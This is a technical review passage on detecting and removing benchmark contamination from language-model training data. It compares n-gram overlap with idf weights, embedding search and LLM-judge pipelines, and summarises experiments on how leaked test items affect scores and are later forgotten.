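In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, decontamination removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples in one multilingual dataset, or 17.4%. According to the report, most of these removals were false positives, which are common in multilingual data, so the count overstates how much of the dataset was contaminated. The same procedure removed 47 of 219,223 examples from another multilingual dataset.

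*CIDR* (2026), which describes a collection of industrial source code, reports an unweighted scan. Its developers removed every file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution, 907 files out of 404,720. One programming exercise accounts for 380 of them because its PHP solution uses a standard way of splitting a list. The developers concluded that most of the matching files contained short, generic code rather than copied solutions, but removed them anyway to be safe. Rarity weights might have spared some of these files, as might a rule that required most of the solution to match, even with equal weights. Neither would have helped if the standard code makes up the whole solution.

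N-gram searches can also miss copied benchmark items. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for fine-tuning an open model, took about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each benchmark item and dropped any training example that contained at least half of them. It also ran an exhaustive n-gram search, which found 26 matching pairs of training examples and benchmark items. A manual review of further candidates confirmed another 42 pairs, so the exhaustive search had caught 38% of the known total. Most were problems from AIME 2024, copied word for word or lightly reformatted. The search did not use decon, so the percentage doesn't apply to decon. But decon also depends on exact n-grams, and both *K2-Horizon* and *Jais 3* acknowledge that it cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

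### What the near-exact matches imply

About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches in *K2-Horizon*, or 87%, scored at least 0.95, and the developers describe most of what they removed as near-exact copies. These high-scoring matches are unlikely to be the simplest kind of false alarm, because two unrelated documents will hardly ever share almost all of a long question by accident.

The figure reveals much less about how people copy test questions, because the settings almost guarantee it. Take a question whose 8-token n-grams are all equally rare, on a page that also gives the exact answer, and change one word in the middle. The change breaks eight n-grams. If the question has m tokens, the score becomes

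1 − 0.75 × 8 / (m − 7)

A copy that loses one word in the middle scores below 0.85 if the question has fewer than 47 tokens, so it isn't counted. If the question has 47 to 126 tokens, the copy is counted but scores below 0.95. Only copies of questions with 127 tokens or more can still rank as near-exact. The scan therefore misses most edited copies of short questions, and the matches it does find will be mainly exact copies. The 87% could come from a corpus with very few edited copies or from one with a great many.

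Weighting matters least for near-exact matches, so a scan with equal weights and the same threshold would probably have found most of the 172,000. The weights are more likely to have affected the result for the remaining matches, about 25,000, which scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

Suppose ten of a question's 40 n-grams belong to a standard closing phrase found in 5,000 of 100,000 index entries, and the other 30 occur in one entry each. A website copies the question and the answer but leaves out the closing phrase. With equal weights the page scores 0.81 and stays in the corpus, while with idf weights it scores 0.94 and the developers remove it. Cases like this would favour weighting, but the published figures don't show how many of the 25,000 are like this.

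Pages that weighting correctly excludes are even harder to count. They share only stock phrases with the benchmark, so they fall below the threshold and don't appear in any list of matches. The longer n-grams in *K2-Horizon* probably make such pages less common, because fewer 8-token phrases than 5-token phrases recur across benchmark items.

To measure the effect of idf weighting, a team would have to scan the same corpus twice, once with idf weights and once with equal weights, and read the documents that only one scan flags. Decon has a command for comparing the results of two runs. *K2-Horizon*, *Jais 3* and *FLUX* report no such comparison, so readers cannot tell from their counts whether the weights changed which documents the developers removed.

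## False alarms and missed copies in checked samples

The number of flagged documents gives an error rate only if someone compares those documents with the test items. False alarms are easier to measure than misses because anyone with the flagged documents can read them, as the Jais 3 team did with decon's matches. To measure misses, researchers have to plant copies themselves or search again with a more sensitive method, since nobody has a list of the copies a scan overlooked.

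### How many removals were mistakes

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, checked removals from reinforcement learning data. Reinforcement learning here means a stage of training in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can verify. The audit covers 16 open collections of mathematics problems, with 1.67 million training items, and six benchmarks, including GSM8K and three years of AIME. An existing pipeline proposed 21,796 pairs of a training item and a benchmark item that looked alike, and Xin compared eight policies for deciding which training items to remove.

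Two of the policies compare only the wording. The "exact" policy removes an item whose text is identical or nearly identical to a benchmark question's. The "lexical" policy also removes an item if at least half of the 13-grams match, or if a standard estimate of the overlap between the two texts reaches 70%. Xin describes no rarity weights in either policy.

Five semantic policies add a comparison of embeddings to the lexical policy. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, with 1 for a perfect match. The five policies differ only in the similarity they require, which ranges from 0.80 to 0.98. The last policy, "adjudicated", removes exact matches and any item that a language model judged to pose the same problem as a benchmark item, or a problem that includes it. For pairs the model had not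 judged, the policy uses fixed thresholds.

Two reviewers labelled 594 of the pairs without seeing any scores or each other's labels. They agreed on 89.4%, and a third pass settled the rest. The reviewers also checked 80 training items together with every benchmark item the pipeline had matched to them, because an item wrongly matched to one question may be a real copy of another. Xin counted a removal as false only if all of the item's matches were false.

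| Policy | Removed from all 1.67 million items | Removed among the 80 checked | Confirmed false | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 82 | 0 | – | 100% | 7% |
| Lexical | 1,021 | 4 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Semantic, 0.98 | 1,106 | 4 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Semantic, 0.95 | 1,491 | 5 | 1 | 82% | 63% |
| Semantic, 0.90 | 2,720 | 7 | 3 | 67% | 88% |
| Semantic, 0.85 | 7,701 | 25 | 19 | 28% | 97% |
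| Semantic, 0.80 | 16,067 | 59 | 52 | 16% | 99% |
| Adjudicated | 1,314 | 6 | 0 | 98% | 98% |

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that the reviewers confirmed, and recall is the share of confirmed pairs that the policy flagged. Both columns come from 146 pairs that Xin held back, some from three collections that weren't used to choose a threshold. Recall covers only copies that the pipeline proposed, so copies it didn't propose don't lower any policy's recall.

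At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 sampled removals (88%) were false, partly because the pipeline only proposes pairs with a similarity of at least 0.80, so the policy removes every semantic candidate without further checks. The sample is also small, with about five items from each collection, and the rate among all 16,067 removals could be quite different. Lower thresholds find nearly all the copies but also remove many unrelated problems, and no threshold had both precision and recall above 90%.

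The adjudicated policy did much better, but six removals are too few to show that it never errs. The reviewers also could not decide whether one of the six was correct. If every uncertain pair counts as an error, the policy's precision was 94% on the held-back pairs and 81% on the other 448.

Of the eight policies, the lexical one is the most relevant here because it is the closest to an unweighted version of decon's overlap. It missed 70% of the confirmed copies in the held-back pairs. Its precision is uncertain, because it was 70% on those pairs but only 18% on the others. Xin drew at most two pairs from each of many categories and weighted each pair by the size of its category, so a single false pair can represent many others. This may explain most of the difference.

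Word matching can produce many false alarms even when it requires a match to an answer option. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on the DCLM-baseline corpus, flagged a page if it contained the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of the answer options. Inspection still found many false positives. The last sentence of an exam question is often "Which of the following is true?", and a short option could appear anywhere on a long page. Decon's requirement that the answer appear near the question should avoid some of these errors.

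### Copies planted on purpose

Yang and colleagues showed early on that rewording defeats an n-gram search. For each of three MMLU subjects, they assembled 100 random pairs of questions and 100 pairs of a question and its reworded version. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A 10-gram test scored between 0.82 and 1 on unaltered copies, but 0 on English rewordings and Chinese translations.

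The zero was nearly guaranteed, because a language model reworded each question repeatedly until a detector such as n-gram overlap no longer recognised it. The experiment shows that copies that evade such a detector are easy to make, but it does not measure how often ordinary websites or synthetic datasets contain them. Yang and colleagues also tried an embedding search followed by a check with GPT-4, which scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the same altered pairs.

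NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a report on two open models, describes a similar combination and a more informative test of it. The developers used it to check their post-training data against 30 benchmarks, in four stages:

1. Normalisation reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out templates that recur across its dataset.
2. Retrieval compares the sample with every benchmark question and shortlists the most similar pairs. One signal is the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word n-grams that occur in the sample. The other is the embedding similarity between parts of the two texts.
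3. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judges each shortlisted pair. It chooses a label, such as direct copy, paraphrase, leaked answer, leaked method or mere similarity of style, and rates the severity from 0 to 4.
4. The pipeline removes a sample if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3.

The second stage weights all n-grams equally. Stripping templates in the first stage partly substitutes for rarity weighting, because it removes stock instructions before the comparison.

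To test the pipeline, the developers took all the questions in GPQA Diamond and in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They altered each one in 13 ways, most at several strengths, which produced 14,063 copies. They mixed in 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. N-gram overlap alone, with a threshold of 50%, found 26.3% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks, embedding similarity alone found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. The judge found 79.1% of the altered GPQA Diamond questions. The judge raised one false alarm in the whole test.

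The next table gives the share of altered copies that at least one of the three methods found, for six of the alterations.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 97% | 93% |
| Translation | 95% | 79% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90% | 69% |
| Problem restated in more general terms | 74% | 65% |
| Words deleted | 67% | 55% |

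These percentages depend on the mix of alterations the developers chose, and real copies may be altered differently. If most copies on the web are verbatim, an n-gram search would find far more than a quarter of them. Some of the misses are hardly errors, because a question that has lost most of its words may no longer be recognisable.

The judge raised only one false alarm, but the unaltered questions came from different benchmarks and posed different problems, which a capable judge should seldom confuse. Xin's reviewers faced harder pairs, many of which had the same scenario with different numbers.

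In the real post-training data, the pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a competition mathematics benchmark. Some of these samples were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a different quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. The translated problems share almost no n-grams with the benchmark.

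The judge rated only about 3% of the shortlisted pairs as severe contamination. This suggests that deleting everything on such a shortlist would mostly remove legitimate data, which agrees with Xin's result at 0.80. The other 97% is not an error rate for n-gram matching, because the shortlist was deliberately wide and also relied on embeddings. The 3% figure also depends on the judge's accuracy, which NVIDIA measured only on the synthetic copies.

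### Restated problems in Olmo 3's data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for "semantic duplicates" that earlier filtering had left behind. These are training examples from which a model could learn to solve a particular test item, however different the wording. Training on such examples is "soft contamination".

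They searched five of Olmo 3's datasets: 1% samples of the general pretraining mix and of Dolmino, the mix for midtraining (a later stage on more selective data), and three post-training sets in full. For each test item and each dataset, they found the texts with the most similar embeddings and had Gemini 3 Flash compare up to 100 of them with the item. A stronger Gemini model then checked the flagged pairs.

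Ettinger and colleagues focused decon on the midtraining data and the long-context data taken from the same pools. They chose these stages because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Only one of the five datasets searched, Dolmino, comes from these stages, so the overall results do not measure what decon misses.

The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for all of MBPP's basic coding exercises. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list into one plain list. Dolmino contains a function that does this by a different method, with different variable names and comments. The function remained after Decon scanned Dolmino against the benchmarks in Olmo 3's evaluation suite, which includes MBPP.

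It is doubtful that this counts as a miss. Programmers flatten lists all the time, and whoever wrote the function probably never saw MBPP. A language model sorted the CodeForces duplicates, and a sample of the MBPP ones, by how they related to the test item:

| Relation to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
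| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the largest for both benchmarks. Many of those examples were written independently of the test item, so a search for copied text is unlikely to find them. They may still help a model on the test.

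Spiesberger and colleagues also ran several published filters on the duplicates. GPT-3's 13-gram rule removed 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs, GPT-4's rule of 50 matching characters removed 6.5%, and their reproduction of Olmo 3's pipeline removed 5.8%. All the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

A fairer measure excludes pairs that only share an algorithm. Of the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, about 176 were nearly word for word. The Olmo 3 pipeline removed 67 pairs of any kind, so even if all 67 were near-verbatim, it missed about 109 of the 176, or 62%. That figure may be too high, because some of the pairs may come from data that had already been filtered, which would have removed the easy copies before the test. It is also unclear whether the test used idf weights, because Spiesberger and colleagues list Olmo 3's method as one that starts from a 13-gram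 match, while decon's example configuration uses 5-grams.

The MBPP result is reliable because the judge accepted 40% of the closest matches as duplicates and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. The CodeForces result is less certain. With 468 problems and up to 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets, the first judge may have checked as many as 234,000 pairs, and the 1,150 confirmed duplicates are about 0.5% of that. A 0.5% error rate after both checks could therefore account for all of them. The second check makes this unlikely, but the hand-checked sample of 190 pairs is too small to rule it out. The judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one.

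The search also found that one of the post-training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since corrected this. Any overlap score would have detected these copies, so most likely no effective scan had compared that dataset with ZebraLogic.

### What models gained from the duplicates

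Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves to see whether the duplicates raised scores. Scores rose most on the murder mysteries in MuSR, long stories that a program builds from a logical outline. The duplicates told new stories based on the same outlines, or on outlines with some of the irrelevant clues changed, and included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to as much as 87.5% on the half with duplicates and 87.9% on the half without. Training on exact copies raised accuracy about as much. Training on the most similar texts in Olmo 3's own data, none of which were duplicates, made almost no difference.

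The two halves gained equally, even though the training data contained no duplicates of the mysteries in the second half, only other mysteries from the same generator. The gain on the second half therefore can't come from leaked items. The model seems to have learned how to handle this kind of puzzle, and new mysteries with equally good solutions might have taught it just as well. Spiesberger and colleagues called the improvement shallow because accuracy on a different set of detective stories stayed flat. That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 was only slightly better than guessing on those stories both before and after.

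Exact copies of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other half, as expected from memorisation. Rewritten solutions raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of the learning carried over to another test. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised accuracy, and one combination of changes lowered it by more than eight points.

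In a second experiment with a smaller dose of duplicates, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth pass and the tenth.

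Spiesberger and colleagues call the dose realistic, but they derived it from MBPP, whose exercises resemble everyday code, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. One in twenty training examples was a murder mystery, which is a large share for one kind of puzzle.

### Why rarity weights may lose adapted problems

The names and numbers in an arithmetic problem are usually its rarest parts, so changing them lowers a copy's match score more under idf weights than under equal weights.

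Yang and colleagues quote a problem from the GSM8K test set. Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The problem asks for the sum of the father's and brother's present ages, which is 50. It has 40 words and therefore 36 5-grams, eight of which contain Emil's name or a number.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100,000 benchmark items, each of the eight 5-grams occurs only in this item, and each of the other 28 occurs in 100 items. The eight then have an idf of 11.5 each, and the others 6.9.

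| Version of the problem | Plain overlap | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Emil becomes Omar, 19 becomes 17 and 24 becomes 22 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Name and numbers kept, "but" becomes "and", "sum" becomes "total" | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| A problem of the same form in GSM8K's training set, about Diane, Alex and Allison | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Plain overlap ranks the version about Omar as the closer copy, while weighted overlap ranks the one that keeps Emil as closer. The assumed counts probably exaggerate the difference, because in a real pool, phrases such as "his dad but twice as" would be nearly as rare as the ones with numbers.

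In decon, the answer matters more than the idf weights. An item of this length needs a score of 0.86 to be flagged, so decon would miss both versions with or without the weights. The version about Omar changes the numbers, which changes the correct answer from 50 to 45 and limits the score to at most 0.75. The version that keeps Emil also keeps the answer, but it scores only 0.82 with idf weights and 0.79 without. The weights could decide the outcome only for an even lighter edit that kept the same answer, such as a changed name in the middle of a long question.

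It is also debatable whether decon should find the version about Omar. Xin has a label for problems with the same template and different numbers, and counts removing them as a mistake because they are useful practice and don't give away the answer. NVIDIA told its judge to treat a problem as leaked method, a form of contamination, if it differs from the test question only in surface details or numeric values. Idf weighting lowers the score of the Omar version, which is correct under Xin's rule but hides contamination under NVIDIA's.

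If contamination means text derived from a test item, whether a problem is contaminated depends on how it was written. The problem about Omar is contaminated if somebody adapted it from the one about Emil. The problem about Diane may just follow a common pattern for questions about ages. A judge can't tell which of these happened by reading the two texts alone.

Neither Xin nor NVIDIA nor Spiesberger and colleagues report a direct test of idf weights against equal weights on the same labelled pairs. Such a test would need no new data, because Xin has released the reviewed labels, including those for the pairs with changed numbers, which would be most informative. The result would probably depend on how the tester classified those pairs, since idf-weighted and equally weighted overlap differ most on them.

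## Whether flagged overlap raises benchmark scores

A confirmed copy of a test question in the training data distorts a benchmark only if it leads the model to get more answers right. The easiest way to look for this effect is to drop the flagged items from the benchmark and recompute the model's score. Removing the flagged documents from the training data and training a second model is more reliable but takes far more compute.

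### Re-scoring without the flagged items

*IronLLM* reports a re-scoring based partly on idf weights. Its developers compared benchmark questions with documents in the pre-training corpus and gave each pair this score:

0.75 × weighted overlap of the question + 0.25 × overlap of the answer

The developers kept pairs above 0.3 for further checks. They counted an item as contaminated if the score reached 0.8 or if the answer overlap alone reached 0.5, and settled borderline cases with benchmark-specific rules and manual inspection. Decon also gives the question a weight of 0.75 and the answer 0.25, but none of its rules is nearly as loose as the one for answer overlap. If the limit of 0.3 refers to the same score, a page with the complete answer needs only 7% of the question to exceed it. That is sensible for GSM8K, whose reference answers are worked solutions, but an answer such as "1889"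 appears on a great many pages.

The table shows the model's scores before and after the developers dropped the contaminated items. C-Eval and CMMLU test knowledge in Chinese, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and BBH (Big Bench Hard) is a set of reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | All items | Without flagged items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 76.9 | −1.7 |
| BBH | 37.6 | 37.0 | −0.6 |
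| C-Eval | 47.3 | 47.0 | −0.3 |
| IFEval | 75.6 | 75.7 | +0.1 |
| CMMLU | 49.4 | 49.7 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 60.4 | 61.0 | +0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.1 | 43.1 | +1.0 |
| MBPP | 45.0 | 47.3 | +2.3 |

The developers conclude that contamination had little effect on their results. The changes are hard to interpret, however, because each depends on both the number of items dropped and the model's accuracy on them. If f is the share of items flagged, then

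change = −f × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on the rest)

*IronLLM* does not give f, but the formula sets a lower limit on it. Even if the model solved every flagged GSM8K problem, the developers must have flagged at least 7% of the benchmark for the score to fall by 1.7 points. If they flagged 20%, the model solved about 85% of the flagged problems and 77% of the others.

With the same share flagged in MBPP, the model solved about 36% of the flagged problems and 47% of the others. A leak rarely makes a model worse at a question, so the flagged problems were probably harder, or the difference is partly chance. Dropping a random fifth of MBPP's 500 problems would typically shift the score by about 1.1 points, and dropping a random half would typically shift it by about 2.2.

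Removing items thus changes the difficulty of the test, and re-scoring can't separate this from the effect of a leak. The GSM8K score may have fallen because the model had memorized the flagged problems, or because problems in standard wording are both easier and more likely to match. A change near zero is also inconclusive, because a leak could have raised scores on items that were unusually hard. The results also can't be attributed to idf weighting alone, since the developers added items found by an embedding search of their fine-tuning data.

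Difficulty matters less when comparing two models, because both lose the same items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on text chosen by a filter with models trained on randomly chosen text. Removing 163 items that shared a 13-gram with the corpus changed the filter's advantage from 2.05 to 2.10 points in one comparison and from 2.86 to 2.88 in another. Leaks in those items therefore don't explain the advantage, although they could still have raised both scores.

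Another solution is to write a new test of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k in 2024, a set of arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, and checked that people solved a similar share of the problems in each. If a model does much better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, leaked problems are a likely reason.

### Judging overlap rules by score gains

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, used re-scoring to compare overlap rules. They assumed that a good rule flags the items on which the training data helped the model. They applied four rules to 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models, three Pythia models and the models' training corpora.

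Each rule gives every item a score between 0 and 1. For each possible threshold, Singh and colleagues computed the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the unflagged items. They divided the gain by its standard error and kept the threshold with the highest ratio.

Three of the rules came from earlier reports and add up all the matches in an item. The fourth counts only the longest matching run of tokens. With the fourth rule, 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 with the others. Singh and colleagues suggest that it works better because scraps of a question from many unrelated documents no longer add up to a high score. Decon similarly scores only the matches in one stretch of one document, so some of its precision may come from this rather than from idf.

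Singh and colleagues also varied the length of the n-grams from 8 to 20 tokens. On almost every benchmark, lengths above 8 missed items that seemed to have helped the model. For PIQA, a test of practical common sense, 67.9% of items contained a matching 8-gram but only 33.8% contained a matching 10-gram. The largest Llama model also did well on the extra items found with 8-grams. A missed item lowers the estimated gain in two ways, because it leaves the flagged group and raises the average of the supposedly clean one. Singh and colleagues think this is one reason earlier reports found little effect from contamination.

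Their experiment with match frequency is the most relevant to idf. They ignored n-grams that occurred fewer than 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus, reasonably assuming that a model benefits more from text it has seen often. Raising the minimum either made no difference or stopped flagging items on which the model had an advantage, so even a single occurrence in the corpus was informative.

This supports giving weight to rare matches, but Singh and colleagues did not test the other half of idf, which is reducing the weight of common matches such as stock phrases. Most long n-grams are rare, so requiring at least five occurrences discards most matches of every kind. Some of the loss would therefore have occurred even if rare matches were no more informative than common ones.

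They illustrate both findings with PIQA, which is an awkward case. They score it by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the text of each possible answer. They suspect that any fragment of the correct answer in the training data can raise its probability, even if the fragment has nothing to do with the question. The extra matches might therefore improve scores without any leak. However, they report similar patterns for most other benchmarks.

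The best thresholds required the longest run to cover only 10% to 12% of a GSM8K problem and 8% to 12% of an MMLU problem. One flagged problem is about wheels for 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and its longest match was essentially "cars and 73 motorcycles". Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved it. Singh and colleagues consider a false alarm unlikely, but larger models solve more arithmetic problems even without contamination. Idf would give this unusual phrase extra weight, but not nearly enough to reach decon's threshold of 0.8.

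If such small overlaps help, decon misses much of the text that raises scores. Alternatively, the estimated gain may partly reflect how easy the flagged items are. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a poor rule could look good by flagging easy items. Choosing the threshold with the strongest result also tends to exaggerate the effect. Their largest estimates, 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BBH for the largest Llama model, are therefore probably too high.

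*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies the same measure to MMLU. It flags a question if a web search finds at least 30% of its 8-grams together with the correct answer. This is a single fixed rule, so it doesn't show whether rare matches matter more than common ones, and nobody seems to have repeated that test.

### Training with and without the flagged text

Comparing matched training runs avoids the problem of difficulty because both models are tested on the same questions. Ettinger and colleagues compared two 100-billion-token midtraining runs for Olmo 3, one on data cleaned with decon and the other on the original data.

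Much of the contamination came from existing datasets such as Flan and Nemotron. Flan's creators built it by inserting benchmark data into templates, so the fields of a test item appear in it word for word with standard text between them. Many matches were part of complete validation or test sets. For example, DROP's test questions are hidden, so developers measure performance on its validation questions, which Flan can include.

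Removing the contamination lowered scores on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics benchmark Minerva, in some cases substantially. Other contaminated benchmarks showed no inflation. The models trained with and without the leaked text both solved almost none of the programming problems in DeepSeek LeetCode, and both scored near the maximum on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD. These two results don't show that leaks are harmless, because a test that is far too hard or too easy can't register a gain.

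The drops may be partly due to lost practice rather than memorised test items. Ettinger and colleagues removed matches with every part of each benchmark, including over 60,000 DROP training examples. Losing these legitimate practice examples could lower a score even if the model had memorised no test question. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on murder mysteries helped just as much on mysteries without duplicates, which shows that practice can raise scores without memorisation. But Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted test items in pre-training data and found no gain on unseen items from the same benchmarks. A third run that removed only the test and validation questions would separate the two explanations.

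Two midtraining runs of the larger Olmo 3 model with different random seeds scored 46.5 and 44.1 on Minerva, so a two-point difference in a single pair of matched runs could easily be noise.

The comparison measures the effect of removing everything decon flagged, not the effect of idf weighting alone, since equal weights would also flag a complete test set. To measure what the weighting adds, a developer would also need to train a model on data cleaned with equal weights. That run would be informative only if the two scans flagged noticeably different documents.

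### When a leak lowers the score

The strangest result was on GSM8K, where the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher even though Decon had found the complete benchmark in the original training data. Ettinger and colleagues cite an explanation from Marin, an open project that had encountered the same problem while training a 32-billion-parameter model.

In Marin's first attempt at the final stage of training, a mathematics dataset accidentally included the GSM8K test problems. The model scored 54.7 on GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The standard test prompt contains worked examples with calculator notes between double angle brackets, but the leaked copies lacked these notes. The developers think training on the copies made the notes so unexpected that they disrupted the model's answers. The model's performance looked much more reasonable with a prompt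 in the leaked copies' format.

A second attempt without the leaked problems scored 69.1, but the comparison is not matched because the developers had also replaced the mathematics data and changed how they shuffled the documents. Scores rose from 10.4 to 15.3 on MATH, a harder mathematics test with no known leak, and from 29.3 to 42.7 on HumanEval. Better data and shuffling probably account for some of the improvement on GSM8K too. The contrast between the two prompts is stronger evidence for the format explanation, because it comes from a single model.

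A controlled experiment in *Hubble* offers some support. Wei and colleagues planted items from WinoGrande, a test of pronouns and context, in two forms, with the blank filled in and as multiple-choice questions. They found that accuracy can fall when the test's format differs from that of the planted copies. It is less certain that this explains the Olmo 3 result, because Ettinger and colleagues cite Marin's account without reporting their own test.

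Decon's score can't predict such a reversal, because two copies with the same question and answer can receive equally high scores even if only one matches the test's format.

### Repetition, timing and forgetting

Choosing at random which test questions to add to the training data also answers the objection about difficulty, because the questions left out are, on average, as hard as those added. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) mixed questions from seven benchmarks into web text and trained models from scratch. They inserted some questions 4 times, others 12 times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 out of the training data. They also removed near-duplicate questions, because an inserted question could otherwise have revealed the answer to another.

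The next table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. All four models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the recommended amount under the Chinchilla scaling law.

| Parameters | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
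| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies were enough to raise scores noticeably, and larger models generally gained more. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the 774-million-parameter model's result that a single copy could raise scores by up to 3 points.

More training on other text reduces the effect. The smallest model gained 18 points from 12 copies when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but no detectable amount when it trained on 15 times as much. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies during a short early period, then continued training on clean text. Every level of repetition still raised scores after one more Chinchilla amount of training, but even 144 copies no longer did after five. The forgetting depended on new text, since some of the effect remained when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

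The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3. Training on four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Two of the benchmarks no longer showed a significant advantage, and the other two kept an advantage of about 2 points.

The effect also depends on when the copies appear in training. Gains were smallest for questions that appeared mainly early, larger for those concentrated near the end, and largest for those spread evenly over the whole run, perhaps because each repetition refreshes what the model would otherwise lose.

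These results support checking midtraining data closely. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on 100 billion tokens in midtraining and another 50 billion in its long-context stage. Its Chinchilla amount is about 140 billion tokens, so even a test item at the start of midtraining was followed by only about one Chinchilla amount of text. That much further training did not erase the advantage in Bordt and colleagues' small model. The comparison is rough, because models learn and forget more slowly as developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of training.

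Wei and colleagues trained larger models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert, then inserted each text a random number of times, from 0 to 256. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus. Memorisation depended on how often a text occurred relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies had less effect in the larger one. For six more models, they inserted the texts at different stages of training and found that the models could forget text that did not appear again.

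Contamination may need more repetition to raise scores on tests that require a written solution. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that the scores of models trained on copies of the MATH test set improved sharply at around 100 copies. Larger models again gained more. One possible reason for the extra repetition is that a model can pick the right multiple-choice option from a vague memory of the answer, but has to reproduce most of a solution to benefit on MATH. The experiments also differ in their models and training data, so the numbers of copies aren't directly comparable.

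The effect on scores also depends on which parts of an item leaked. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes planting translation test items in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Planting a sentence together with its translation raised scores, but planting either one alone did not do so consistently. This gives some support to decon's requirement of both a question and its answer, at least for tests in which neither part is much use without the other.

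### What a high score predicts

A weighted overlap near 1 is strong evidence that the training data contained an item, but weaker evidence that the model memorised it. The score measures overlap with a single document, so a question with one copy in the training data gets the same score as a question with 144. The number of matching documents is better evidence of memorisation, especially when combined with their positions in the training run.

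A very rare text can leave no trace in the model, and a higher idf can even accompany a lower chance of memorisation. An n-gram that occurs once has a higher idf in a larger corpus, but a single copy of a text is less likely to be memorised there, according to Wei and colleagues' results. Repeating a text makes memorisation more likely but lowers the text's idf if the counts come from the training data.

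A low score does not rule out memorisation either. Liu and colleagues found that models still completed many passages after the exact text was removed from their training data. To produce such completions deliberately, they also fine-tuned models on data constructed to share no n-gram of the chosen length with a target passage, and the models could still complete the passage word for word. Ordinary web text is unlikely to have this effect, but the experiment shows that the absence of matching n-grams proves little about what a model can reproduce.

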